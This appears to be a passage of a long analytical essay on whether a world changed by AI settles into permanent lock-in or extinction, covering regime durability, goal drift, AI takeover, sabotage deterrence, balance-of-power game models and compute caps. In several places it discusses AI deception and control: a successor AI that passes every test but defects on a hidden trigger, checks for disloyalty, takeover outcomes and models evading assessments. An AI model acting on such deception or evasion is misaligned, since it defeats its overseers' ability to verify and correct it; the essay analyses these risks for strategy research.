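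This definition is useful for deciding which events matter, but lock-in in this sense is too weak to support the one-way premise. Suppose three ideologies each have a one in three chance of shaping the long-run future, and a war raises one ideology's chance to 95 per cent. By this definition, lock-in has occurred, even though there is still a 5 per cent chance that another ideology wins. Finnveden and colleagues even count values as locked in if they last a billion years and then end when aliens arrive. *Beyond Existential Risk* sets a stricter test by requiring that civilisation be extremely unlikely ever to leave the state or its basin of attraction. It rates lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction.

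The definition also applies to worlds with many powers. In one example from Finnveden and colleagues, independent groups settle space in different directions until no single authority could ever unite them. The number of powers is then locked in, while each group's values may remain open. They also argue that a society that has made every stable state permanently very unlikely must already have stabilised something. By this standard, a middle state that lasted forever would be locked in to some extent, and "everything ends in lock-in" would be partly true by definition. To make a real prediction, a defender of the attractor-state argument has to say which feature will become fixed.

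### What the fall of past regimes shows

The most obvious objection comes from history. Tomasik's essay *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* notes that almost every political institution that once seemed robust eventually collapsed, from the Egyptian dynasties to the Soviet Union. Many of their rulers wanted permanence. Hitler's regime was meant to last a thousand years but fell after 12. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but one, but the old religion gradually returned after he died.

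Finnveden and colleagues reply that past regimes fell for reasons that AI could remove. They list foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological or social change that favoured new values, and rebellion. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI systems don't age, technological change might end or might leave the dominant power ahead, and loyal machines wouldn't rebel.

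Removing only some of these causes would achieve little. Suppose that each of the four has a 1 per cent chance per year of ending a regime, so that regimes last about 25 years on average. Eliminating one cause raises the average to about 33 years, and eliminating three raises it to 100. For regimes to last a million years on average, the combined risk from all causes would have to fall to one in a million per year. The evidence on ageing fits this pattern. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Ending ageing might therefore do more to preserve a regime's ideology than to keep its ruler in power.

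Past upheaval shows that regimes fall when they face all these dangers. It is weak evidence about a regime that faces none of them, because no such regime has existed. It is still some reason for caution, because there may be a cause of collapse that nobody has listed.

MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves wildly but always settles in one slot. The comparison shows that history could settle permanently even though it has kept changing so far, but not that it will. We know a roulette ball will stop because we understand friction and can see the slots.

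Biological evolution has run for billions of years without the mix of plants and animals settling into an equilibrium or a repeating cycle. We might expect it to have settled by now if systems that drift for long enough end up in a stable state. Tomasik likewise thinks our descendants may differ from us, including in their values, as much as we differ from the mammals of 50 million years ago.

The evolution objection works well against the idea that civilisation will settle into a permanent state with time alone, but less well against deliberate lock-in, because no organism has ever tried to stop evolution. Natural selection needs variation, which comes from errors in copying genes, and an institution could reduce copying errors in its AI systems almost to zero. But rivals would still differ from one another. Tomasik quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who expects the overall mix of values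 to drift even if each AI's values are well protected, because competition would give some AIs more influence than others. So the objection is stronger if several powers survive than if one has eliminated the rest.

### Whether errors in the goals add up

A regime without enemies might still slowly lose its original purpose. Tomasik quotes Yudkowsky's warning about an AI that modifies itself a billion times without proving each change correct. If each change has a one in a million chance of corrupting its goals, the AI has a 37 per cent chance of keeping them through a million changes, and practically no chance of keeping them through a billion. To have a 90 per cent chance of keeping them through a billion, the risk per change has to be about one in ten billion. Yudkowsky concludes that the AI must prove its changes correct, but Tomasik doubts that this is feasible for learning systems whose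 workings nobody fully understands. He also points out that the goals of a complex AI society may not be stored in any one place where someone could protect them.

Errors accumulate if each generation takes its goals only from the one before. Finnveden and colleagues propose that a stored copy of the founders' original system also examine every new generation, so that a corrupted one would have to pass that check too. Suppose a fresh copy of the original has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving a corrupted successor. If nine copies judge independently, a majority will wrongly approve it only about once in 80 million cases.

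The nine copies are the same mind, however, so an argument that misleads one may mislead them all, in which case the risk is back to 1 per cent. A successor might also behave well in every test and act against the institution only when it sees something the testers can't produce, such as the factors of a particular enormous number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising systems closely whenever such an unusual input appears, and inspecting their internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

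If all this fails, the institution can avoid the source of the trouble by forbidding its AI systems to consider dangerous arguments, halting philosophy, or stopping technological and social change altogether. Finnveden and colleagues note that even an incoherent set of values could survive this way. These measures greatly weaken the objection about errors if the regime is content to stagnate. They help less if it wants to keep learning and growing, which may be true of an actor that has just won a race to build the most advanced technology in history.

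Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. Tomasik leans towards thinking that preserving goals for a long time is pretty hard. Even if it happens, he thinks values may first drift so far that people today would find them almost completely alien. Such drift would delay lock-in, so the intermediate period would last longer.

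### Whether the rulers might reopen the future

MacAskill accepts that a global dictator might later give up power or reconsider his values. He considers this less likely than it would be in an open society, because a dictator doesn't have to defend his views or even hear opposing ones. But even a small chance of reversal adds up over time. If an immortal ruler has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of restoring free politics, his regime has a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting a million.

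To keep a later change of mind from undoing lock-in, a ruler has to bind himself, either by making his own values unchangeable or by handing control to an AI system that will ignore his later wishes. Finnveden and colleagues concede that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goal they could never revise. But rulers who feared that their colleagues or their own future selves would change their minds would have a reason to do it, and rivals who wanted a compromise to last might also agree to bind themselves. Nobody knows how common these motives would be among the few people able to act on them. MacAskill expects events this century to remove only about a third of the variance in the future's value.

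### What extinction ends

Extinction seems much easier to classify than lock-in, because no humans would be left to undo it, but MacAskill argues that civilisation might not end with humanity. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that another species would develop a technological civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of space.

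If both chances are exactly 50 per cent, the region has a 25 per cent chance of staying empty. That fits his suggestion that someone who values all civilisations equally might consider preventing human extinction 75 per cent less valuable than before. The estimates are rough, and he notes in the Forethought essay that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also seriously threaten the planet's habitability.

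For most purposes, this kind of recovery is too slow to matter. If a new civilisation has a 50 per cent chance of arising over 500 million years, the chance of it arising in any given decade is about 1 in 70 million. A model that covers the next thousand years can treat this chance as zero.

Extinction caused by AI is different because another civilisation could already exist when humanity dies out. MacAskill expects that AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on building their own civilisation, which would plausibly keep aliens out. One AI might control everything, or several might share power, dispute treaties and leave the future open. The second outcome fits the definition of a middle state, except that no humans are left.

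Whether an outcome is absorbing therefore depends on the feature that we track.

| Outcome | Feature tracked | Could it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Whether humans exist | No, unless a later civilisation recreates them |
| Human extinction | Whether this part of space has a civilisation | Possibly, but probably only after many millions of years |
| AI takeover | Whether people hold power | Only if the AIs' goals or strength change |
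| AI takeover | Whether several actors share power | They may share it from the start |
| New world dictatorship | Who rules | Yes, by any of the usual causes |
| Long-established rule by loyal AI | The values of those in power | Perhaps not for millions of years |

If the question is whether humanity will survive, extinction is, for practical purposes, absorbing in the strict sense. Lock-in never quite meets that standard, because aliens, exhausted resources or an unknown source of drift could end it. Rule by loyal AI comes close enough to count as absorbing over any period people plan for, if the ruling institution has no rivals, has solved the problem of drift and has left nobody able to change its goals. Winning an AI race doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

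A better model would therefore split lock-in into a new regime, which can still fall, and an established one, which can't. Suppose that each decade a new regime has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing back into the unregulated middle state and a 20 per cent chance of becoming established. Two out of three new regimes then become permanent. In the earlier worked example, this lowers the share of histories that end in lock-in from 57 per cent to 47 per cent. The most important estimate is how quickly a new regime can make itself safe compared with how quickly its enemies or members can bring it down.

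## Whether a balance among several AI powers can last

If no single actor wins, several powers could go on sharing the world. A balance among them can last only if no power can expect to gain by attacking another and something corrects small shifts in strength before they grow large. Five equally strong states may all prefer peace this year, but if one of them keeps growing slightly faster than the rest and nobody responds, it will eventually stand to gain by attacking.

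### Why states fight when both would prefer a deal

War destroys lives and resources, so two states can normally divide what they both want in a way that leaves each better off than fighting would. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states sometimes fight anyway. One reason he gave is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to respect today's bargain, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it can demand more. Its rival knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell developed the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), stressing the danger of large, rapid shifts in power.

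An example with invented numbers shows how small a shift can be enough. Two states want the same resource, and its benefits over all future years add up to 1. Each year counts 5 per cent less than the year before, so this year's benefits are worth 0.05. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war now. The winner would keep the whole resource permanently, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the declining state.

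If it keeps the peace, the most it can get this year is all of this year's benefits, 0.05. From next year on, the rising state takes the gains from every bargain and offers only just enough to make war unattractive. If the declining state's chance of winning is then p′, that offer is worth p′ − 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most

0.05 + 0.95(p′ − 0.1)

This is less than 0.4 if p′ is below about 0.47, so a drop in the declining state's chance of winning from 50 to 46 per cent within a year is enough to start a war. Both sides would do better with a permanent equal split, which would give each 0.5, while war gives each only 0.4. But the declining state can't rely on getting that split. If its chance of winning later drops to 20 per cent, the rising state can offer it 0.1 and keep the rest.

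The danger comes from the speed of the shift. If the drop from 50 to 20 per cent takes ten years, at three points a year, the rising state can offer enough each year to make up for the coming loss, but it can't if AI compresses the same drop into one year.

Raising the cost of war does little to prevent it at first. If war costs 0.4 instead of 0.1, the threshold for p′ falls only from 47 to 45 per cent, because a costlier war also weakens the declining state's threats in later bargaining. But once the cost exceeds 0.45, fighting now is worth less than this year's benefits alone, so the declining state has no reason to fight, however far it expects to decline.

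Nuclear weapons probably raise the damage from a great-power war above that level, so whether a balance lasts depends heavily on whether AI could take away a rival's ability to retaliate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe fears that AI might find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. They also report Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart such attempts, even by a superintelligence. Still, they warn that a state that wrongly fears a disarming strike might be quick to launch its weapons in a crisis.

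They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states may disagree about which is stronger. If each believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects to get 0.6 from war, and no division of 1 can give both that much. A secret cyberattack could cause this kind of disagreement, because the victim might enter a confrontation without knowing that its forces no longer work properly.

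### Whether sabotage could replace war

A state that fears being overtaken can sabotage its rival's AI programme to prevent the shift in power, which is less drastic than going to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a deterrence regime based on the threat of such sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If every major power expects its rivals to disable any project that looks like a bid for dominance, none of them has much reason to start one. A state would begin with covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI, with each step giving the rival a chance to back down.

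*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies general deterrence theory to the proposal and lists seven conditions for success. The rival must be unable to build the dangerous system without crossing a red line, and the state making the threat must be able to monitor that line and communicate it. That state must also be evidently able and willing to carry out the threat. The threatened damage must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must take harms and benefits into account. MIRI doubts that MAIM meets most of these conditions.

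Detection is difficult because AI improves in broad, unpredictable ways, and developers can make a model much more capable after its main training. Even the developers don't know in advance how good it will be at tasks such as finding software flaws, and a foreign government has to find out through spies. Inspections would help, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to get them by threatening sabotage. MIRI calls this circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't yet see.

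Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to spy on AI projects. They propose fully autonomous AI research as a red line and say that, by most projections, it would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. But recognising that a company has crossed the line may take much of that time. METR's team needed 11 weeks, even with Anthropic's cooperation, to assess how far AI was speeding up the company's research.

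A state can also approach a red line in small steps, with AI taking over a little more of the research each month, so that no single month looks worth a crisis. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But deterrence is easier in that case, because everyone would immediately notice a national blackout, but not a gradual increase in automated research.

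It is also unclear whether sabotage would work. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to destroy centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If an attack corrupts a model during training, the model's developers can go back to an earlier saved version. In the tabletop exercises described in the essay, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both down but never stopped either.

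In the worked example, suppose that sabotage either keeps the declining state's chance of winning at 50 per cent or fails and lets it drop to 20. Even if sabotage costs nothing, it has to succeed about 90 per cent of the time before the declining state prefers it to war. Sabotage that reliably slows a rival is more useful, because stretching a one-year shift over ten years removes the declining state's reason to fight. The exercises therefore give MAIM some support, though a tenfold slowdown would be a lot to expect from covert attacks.

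Hendrycks and Khoja argue that current AI projects are easy to damage. The largest data centres are hard to hide underground because they are so big and give off so much heat, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money needed for research. They also think a rival that fortifies its data centres and refuses to negotiate would reveal its intentions, which would justify a stronger response.

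Escalation is the hardest problem. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues: a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope that the attacks fail. To deter it, its rivals would have to threaten something beyond the programme, and MIRI argues that this makes the arrangement much more dangerous. Rehman and his colleagues also worry that bad intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, and that agreed steps of escalation reduce them. This is a fair answer to someone who proposes an unrestricted race instead, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk is low.

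Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the prediction that MAIM will happen into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as its rival. He gives a 70 per cent probability that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent probability that it will use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and if that happens too, a 60 per cent probability that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives him a probability of about 25 per cent that threats or attacks will delay development for at least six months. Whether the resulting standoff could last for years or decades is a separate question for him. He thinks it would depend on verification, because a state that can't tell whether its rival is cheating will want to cheat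 first.

Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, hope only that it will hold for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement. MAIM could at best lower the exit rate for a while, and each maiming attack could itself start the war it was meant to prevent.

### What RAND's game models predict

Game theory can show whether mutual threats lead to restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), models the competition between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. In Root's version, economic growth is highest when both countries cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Abraham, Kavner and Moon had earlier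 studied the same race for RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

Suppose two countries each get a payoff of 3 a year if neither sabotages the other, and 1 if both do. If only one sabotages the other, it gets 4 and the victim gets 0. Each country then does better by choosing sabotage whatever its rival does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is peaceful and 1 instead of 0 if the rival is not. Both therefore choose sabotage and get 1 each.

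In the textbook version of the game, repeated play can sustain cooperation. If each year counts 10 per cent less than the year before, and a single act of sabotage ends cooperation for good, then cooperating for ever is worth 30 and sabotage only 13 (4 this year and 9 from all the later years of mutual sabotage). In Root's models of the AI race, repeated play instead makes competition worse, as do pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons", new weapons that an AI breakthrough makes possible.

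A wonder weapon could undo the benefit of repetition, because future punishment doesn't deter a country that expects its rival to be unable to punish anyone. In the invented game, suppose that a year of sabotage also gives a country a 50 per cent chance of getting ahead and building a weapon that ends the contest, and that winning this way is worth 60. The total value of sabotage then rises from 13 to 38.5, which is more than the 30 from cooperation.

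Root finds that conditions for cooperation could return once he includes dangers both countries share, such as misuse of AI, loss of control over it or its spread to others. If the dash for the weapon has a 30 per cent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, its value in the invented game drops to about 27, and cooperation is again the better choice. But this depends on how likely leaders think a disaster is. A government that puts the risk at 10 per cent would value the dash at nearly 35 and go ahead.

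Even the bleak equilibrium, in which two countries keep damaging each other's data centres, is an intermediate state as long as the sabotage doesn't escalate. The countries waste a great deal, but both survive and neither gains by stopping alone. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests a less hostile approach in which the two countries show restraint, give each other assurances and make themselves more resilient, instead of threatening preventive war.

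### Whether rivals would unite against a leader

Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that the main reason to expect several AI powers to survive is that, when there are more than two, the weaker ones can combine against the leader. He accepts that a leader's advantages tend to build on one another. In strategy games such as Civilization, for example, more land brings more people, science and soldiers, so a human player who gets ahead of the computer's empires soon becomes unbeatable. But in games between several people, the others see this coming and form an alliance. Over time the alliances usually settle into two blocs of roughly equal strength.

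Beren expects AI powers to behave similarly unless the leader improves itself so quickly that nobody can react. He thinks this is unlikely in a close race, partly because training a new model takes three to six months, so a leader a few months ahead completes very few rounds of improvement before its rivals start. If returns to size eventually diminish, he thinks the resulting balance could last indefinitely and survive random shocks, though he also calls confident predictions about this foolhardy.

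His argument depends on how many powers join the alliance. Suppose the leader has 30 per cent of all military strength and four others have 20, 20, 15 and 15 per cent. The leader can defeat any one of them, but together they are more than twice as strong. If the leader's strength grows 20 per cent a year faster than theirs, it overtakes all four combined in a little under five years. If a 20 per cent power and a 15 per cent power stay neutral, the other two have 35 per cent between them, and the leader overtakes them in about ten months. Each power would like the others to do the fighting, so some may well stay out.

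History gives little reason to assume that enough powers will join forces against the strongest one. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) used eight case studies of international systems, covering more than 2,000 years, to test whether balances restore themselves, and found no general tendency towards balance. Most earlier tests had looked at modern Europe and the global system that grew out of it. In some systems several powers lasted for centuries, while in others a single one, such as Assyria, Rome or the Chinese state of Qin, came to dominate. Qin's rivals saw the danger and formed alliances, but Qin broke up the alliances and had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC.

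Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* summarises its author's *World Politics* review essay on four books, which comes to a similar conclusion. The evidence contradicts strong versions of the theory. It may support a weak version, in which states feel pressure to respond to a rising power without the system as a whole necessarily becoming balanced. For AI powers, this means that they are likely to try to form an alliance against the leader, but not likely to succeed.

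AI would also change the conditions that produced these outcomes. Beren notes that coalitions form more easily in games than they did historically, because players can talk instantly and care mostly about winning. AI powers could communicate just as quickly. But he thinks that internal disorder was the main limit on empires until about the 17th century, and that AI systems could largely avoid it. They could share information almost instantly, and a well-designed system wouldn't have officials who put their own interests first. So alliances might form faster, but conquest might also be more worthwhile, because the conqueror could govern what it seized.

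Even an alliance that reliably restores the balance has to do so safely. Suppose a leader emerges every 20 years and its rivals always defeat it, but each war has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction. The balance then has a 77 per cent chance of surviving a century and about an 8 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. Only corrections short of war, such as trade restrictions or faster arming by the weaker powers, could keep the exit rate near zero.

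### Whether defence could make attack pointless

If defence becomes strong enough, the powers may not need to correct shifts in strength. Under defence-dominance, territory and resources are much easier to hold than to seize. In the worked example, if an attacker has at most a 10 per cent chance of winning, however much stronger it is, an attack would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 at best. A declining state would have no reason to strike early, because it could still hold its share after falling behind, so the commitment problem would disappear without any state becoming more trustworthy.

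In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill accepts that a defender's advantage has never lasted. Castles and trenches both favoured the defender until attackers found ways to overcome them. He argues that advanced technology might make the advantage permanent, especially if it lasts until there is nothing important left to invent. Researchers disagree about how much the advantage mattered in the past. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) points out that theorists drew most of their ideas about the dangers of offensive advantage from the First World War and then used the same war as their main test of those ideas.

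Space is the most likely place for defence to have a lasting advantage over attack. An attacker would have to cross enormous distances to reach a star system whose owner may have had thousands of years to prepare. MacAskill and Beren both think settled systems could be very hard to conquer. If so, whoever settles a system first could keep it indefinitely.

But this prospect makes the time before settlement more dangerous. MacAskill suggests that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output might be enough to send small, fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies. A power that expects a rival to launch first is in the same position as the declining state in the worked example, except that its loss would be permanent. Beren adds that one AI might stop the others from launching without defeating them on Earth, although it would have to maintain the blockade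 for thousands or even millions of years while its own settlements became secure. That AI might then own nearly everything beyond Earth, even if several powers still shared the planet.

Defence-dominance also conflicts with MAIM. Strong cybersecurity and well-protected data centres make it harder for any AI to attack its competitors, and Beren thinks they make a world with many powers more likely. But MAIM only works if rivals can damage one another's projects. Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity and want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. A government can't fully pursue both policies, and if it switches from leaving its projects vulnerable to protecting them before its rivals do, they may think it is preparing to seek dominance.

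### Whether AI could make promises binding

The commitment problem exists because nobody can hold a strong state to its word. MacAskill thinks AI could change this. Two countries would agree on a treaty and build all their military and law-enforcement AI systems and robots to obey it. Each would need to verify the other's systems, which requires a much better understanding of how AI models work internally than anyone has today. As in an institution run by AI, a stored copy of the original system could check its successors. Both countries might want such a treaty just to avoid the losses from a conflict.

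The treaty wouldn't have to be certain to hold. In the worked example, suppose the treaty promises the declining state half of everything for ever, and the state would have only a 20 per cent chance of winning a war if the treaty failed. The state would then prefer the treaty to war if it thought the treaty had at least a 74 per cent chance of holding. Rivals could reach that level of confidence well before they could prove that each other's systems were completely loyal.

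Timing is a bigger obstacle. Delaney finds it hard to imagine any commitment the United States could make before gaining dominance that would bind it afterwards, when normal international pressure would no longer work. He considers training American AI systems never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build an AI without this restriction, but suspects the United States would be reluctant to accept such a strict limit. The restriction would also have to be in place, and China would have to be able to check it, before the United States pulled far ahead. If AI research accelerates before the tools for inspecting AI models are ready, the treaty would come too late, after power had already shifted.

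A leading state might also choose restraint without a treaty. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that lets a state defeat its rivals from one that lets it do so while losing almost nothing. A state with only the first kind might prefer trade and its own rapid growth to a confrontation, particularly if a few enemy warheads could still reach its cities. This would make the balance last longer, but only until the state could win with so little loss.

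### When a frozen balance becomes lock-in

A treaty or a strong defence can keep several powers in place while ruling out other futures, so a balance that can't change may no longer be an intermediate state. MacAskill treats a permanent balance of power as a possible route to lock-in because the initial division of resources would shape everything that follows.

How much a treaty between AI powers lets them change later depends on its terms. If it only bans conquest, each country can still change its government, its values and its relations with the others. A treaty that fixes each party's share of the universe and the values it must uphold would be a lock-in, with control divided among several parties. Beren suggests that AI powers could escape their stalemate by agreeing to divide the universe according to their relative strength on Earth. Even though no one would have won, a decision made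 within a few years would settle who owned what for as long as the agreement lasted.

Strong defences leave more of the future open at first, because they fix borders without fixing what happens inside them. But they would also protect dictators from foreign armies like those that ended Hitler's regime. Suppose there are ten independent territories, none can help another, and each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of falling under a permanent dictatorship. After 1,000 years, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one is still free of dictatorship, although on average only about 37 per cent of them are. After 10,000 years, all ten powers would still exist, unconquered, but the chance that any of them is still free of dictatorship would be about 1 in 2,300.

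If each closed territory instead had a 2 per cent chance per decade of opening up again, about two-thirds of all territories would be open at any time in the long run. Defence-dominance keeps the world in a middle state only if people inside the territories can still overthrow their rulers.

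## Whether a regulated or paused world can last

Rival powers that don't trust one another could still try to make their world safer by limiting AI. They might halt the most dangerous work everywhere, or allow it only under rules they all enforce. Either approach would weaken one of the forces that push the world out of an intermediate state, for as long as the limits held.

### Bostrom's four difficulties

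In his case against a permanent plateau, Bostrom raised four difficulties with giving up technological progress. Enough people must want to stop, the ban must bind everyone, it must last, and it must not rely on means that themselves transform the human condition. A middle state requires less than that plateau, because countries could cure diseases and settle space while refusing to build superintelligence, and they could revise their rules from time to time. But each difficulty has a counterpart for AI.

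Some unwillingness already exists. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned against handing society over to AI, and that a member of Congress called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence. It also quotes President Trump calling the technology "almost completely good" and opposing any global regulation of it. Bostrom also allows that institutions or attitudes that arose for other reasons could unintentionally stop development. Local opposition to data centres could have a small effect of this kind.

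The less equipment a dangerous AI system requires, the more people a pause or regulation has to bind. If it takes 100,000 advanced chips, a few governments could decide for everyone, but if it takes only one, they would have to stop every university department and criminal gang.

A regulated or paused world is hard to make permanent for a related reason. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture holds that even a neglected capability is eventually developed, for instance because general progress makes it so easy that a tiny effort is enough. A ban on large training runs is vulnerable to this kind of progress.

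### How a limit on training compute works and wears away

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to limit because it depends on physical equipment. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which probably makes such projects visible to other countries. Inspectors can estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time, so a treaty can ban runs that exceed a set number of calculations.

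Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ calculations and a dangerous model would need 10²⁶ with present methods. If each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations per second, 1,000 chips reach the cap in about a month. A dangerous run would need 100,000 chips for about as long, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing it.

Better algorithms get more capability out of each calculation. If efficiency grows by a factor of g every year, a run at the cap is worth gᵗ times as much after t years. It reaches the danger level, a hundredfold gain, after

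ln 100 / ln g

years. The treaty could instead lower the cap each year to cancel out the gain, but the permitted runs would become very small. In the example, a cap a thousand times lower would ban what a single chip can do in a month.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Fixed cap: years until a hundredfold gain | Falling cap: years until one chip can break it in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 6.3 |
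| 6 times | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of nearly three times a year. Across the interval, the hundredfold gain would take between 2.8 and 7.8 years. The paper's data end in 2023 and leave out improvements made after the main training. Researchers at MIRI have argued that progress among more recent models is much faster, but these models are hard to compare because a developer can improve a small model by training it on the output of a stronger one.

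A cap would slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. But it would not stop work on small models, so a lasting limit would probably need controls on research as well. If such controls cut the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.3 times, the fixed cap would hold for nearly 18 years instead of about four. Governments would then have to decide which papers and experiments to forbid, and these rules would be harder to enforce than limits on chips, which inspectors can count.

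All of these limits require verification. A developer could split a training run among many small sites, so inspectors need to know what chips are doing as well as where they are. Faster chips would make verification harder, because fewer of them could do the same work.

Another approach is to limit capability directly. In the second part of his essay on slowing AI, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers this to caps on computing power, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Under his proposal, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators would block the training or deployment of any model that passed one without matching improvements in safety. He does not specify the thresholds.

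More efficient algorithms don't weaken a capability threshold, because it applies however little computing power the developer used. But a regulator can't test a model until it exists, whereas it can count chips before training starts. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports Amodei's own concern that powerful models may evade assessments. A capability threshold also doesn't help with a project the regulator doesn't know about, so the regulator would need some way of tracking chips too.

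### How a coordinated halt compares with the alternatives

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, favour building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. They expect it to lead to a worldwide Halt that lasts until researchers have good reason to believe they can continue without risking catastrophe. They warn that this could take decades of research.

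Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three alternatives. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and gain control of its development everywhere. Under Light-Touch, private companies continue with little government intervention. Threat of Sabotage is a regime of mutual deterrence similar to MAIM. They rate the main dangers of each as follows.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
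|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are judgements by Barnett and Scher, who consider extinction the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. Someone who expects AI systems to be easy to control would rate a National Project or Light-Touch much less harshly. The ratings also don't account for how likely each scenario is to happen. Barnett and Scher call the Halt difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy", and their research agenda lists about 400 open questions.

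Barnett and Scher's views on stability matter more to the attractor-state argument than the ratings. They have seen no credible account of how Light-Touch could be stable in the long run. They expect governments to intervene once AI becomes important to armies and economies, and they expect companies to release dangerous models openly. Threat of Sabotage is stable only while countries can see and damage one another's projects. The Halt is supposed to end when the research succeeds. So Barnett and Scher, who are looking for a way to survive, don't present any of these arrangements as permanent.

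The Halt has the lowest rating for three of the dangers, but its rating for bad lock-in is no better than Light-Touch's. An institution with the power to stop AI development everywhere could misuse that power.

### Whether two rivals would both hold back

A halt also lasts only if the parties resist the temptation to break it. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) models two parties that each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of r, which both parties suffer equally. If neither starts, both get 0.

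Conitzer first assumes that the damage adds up, so two processes cause 2r in damage. He then considers the opposite extreme, in which a second process adds no danger, for instance because self-improvement either always ends humanity or never does. The table shows the payoffs to one party.

| Damage from one process | Does it add up? | Both start | Only this party starts | Only the rival starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
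| 1/4 | Yes | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| 3/4 | Yes | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 |
| 3/2 | Yes | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 |
| 3/2 | No | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 |

If the damage is 1/4, both parties start and gain. If it is 3/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both start and lose. If it is 3/2 and the damage adds up, starting hurts a party more than it helps, so neither has a reason to start and no treaty is needed.

If the damage stays at 3/2 even when both parties start, each party's best choice depends on what its rival does. A party whose rival holds back should hold back too, but a party whose rival has started suffers the damage anyway and may as well collect the benefit. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Conitzer thinks this case resembles the argument that somebody else will build the technology anyway, and that reality probably lies between his two extremes.

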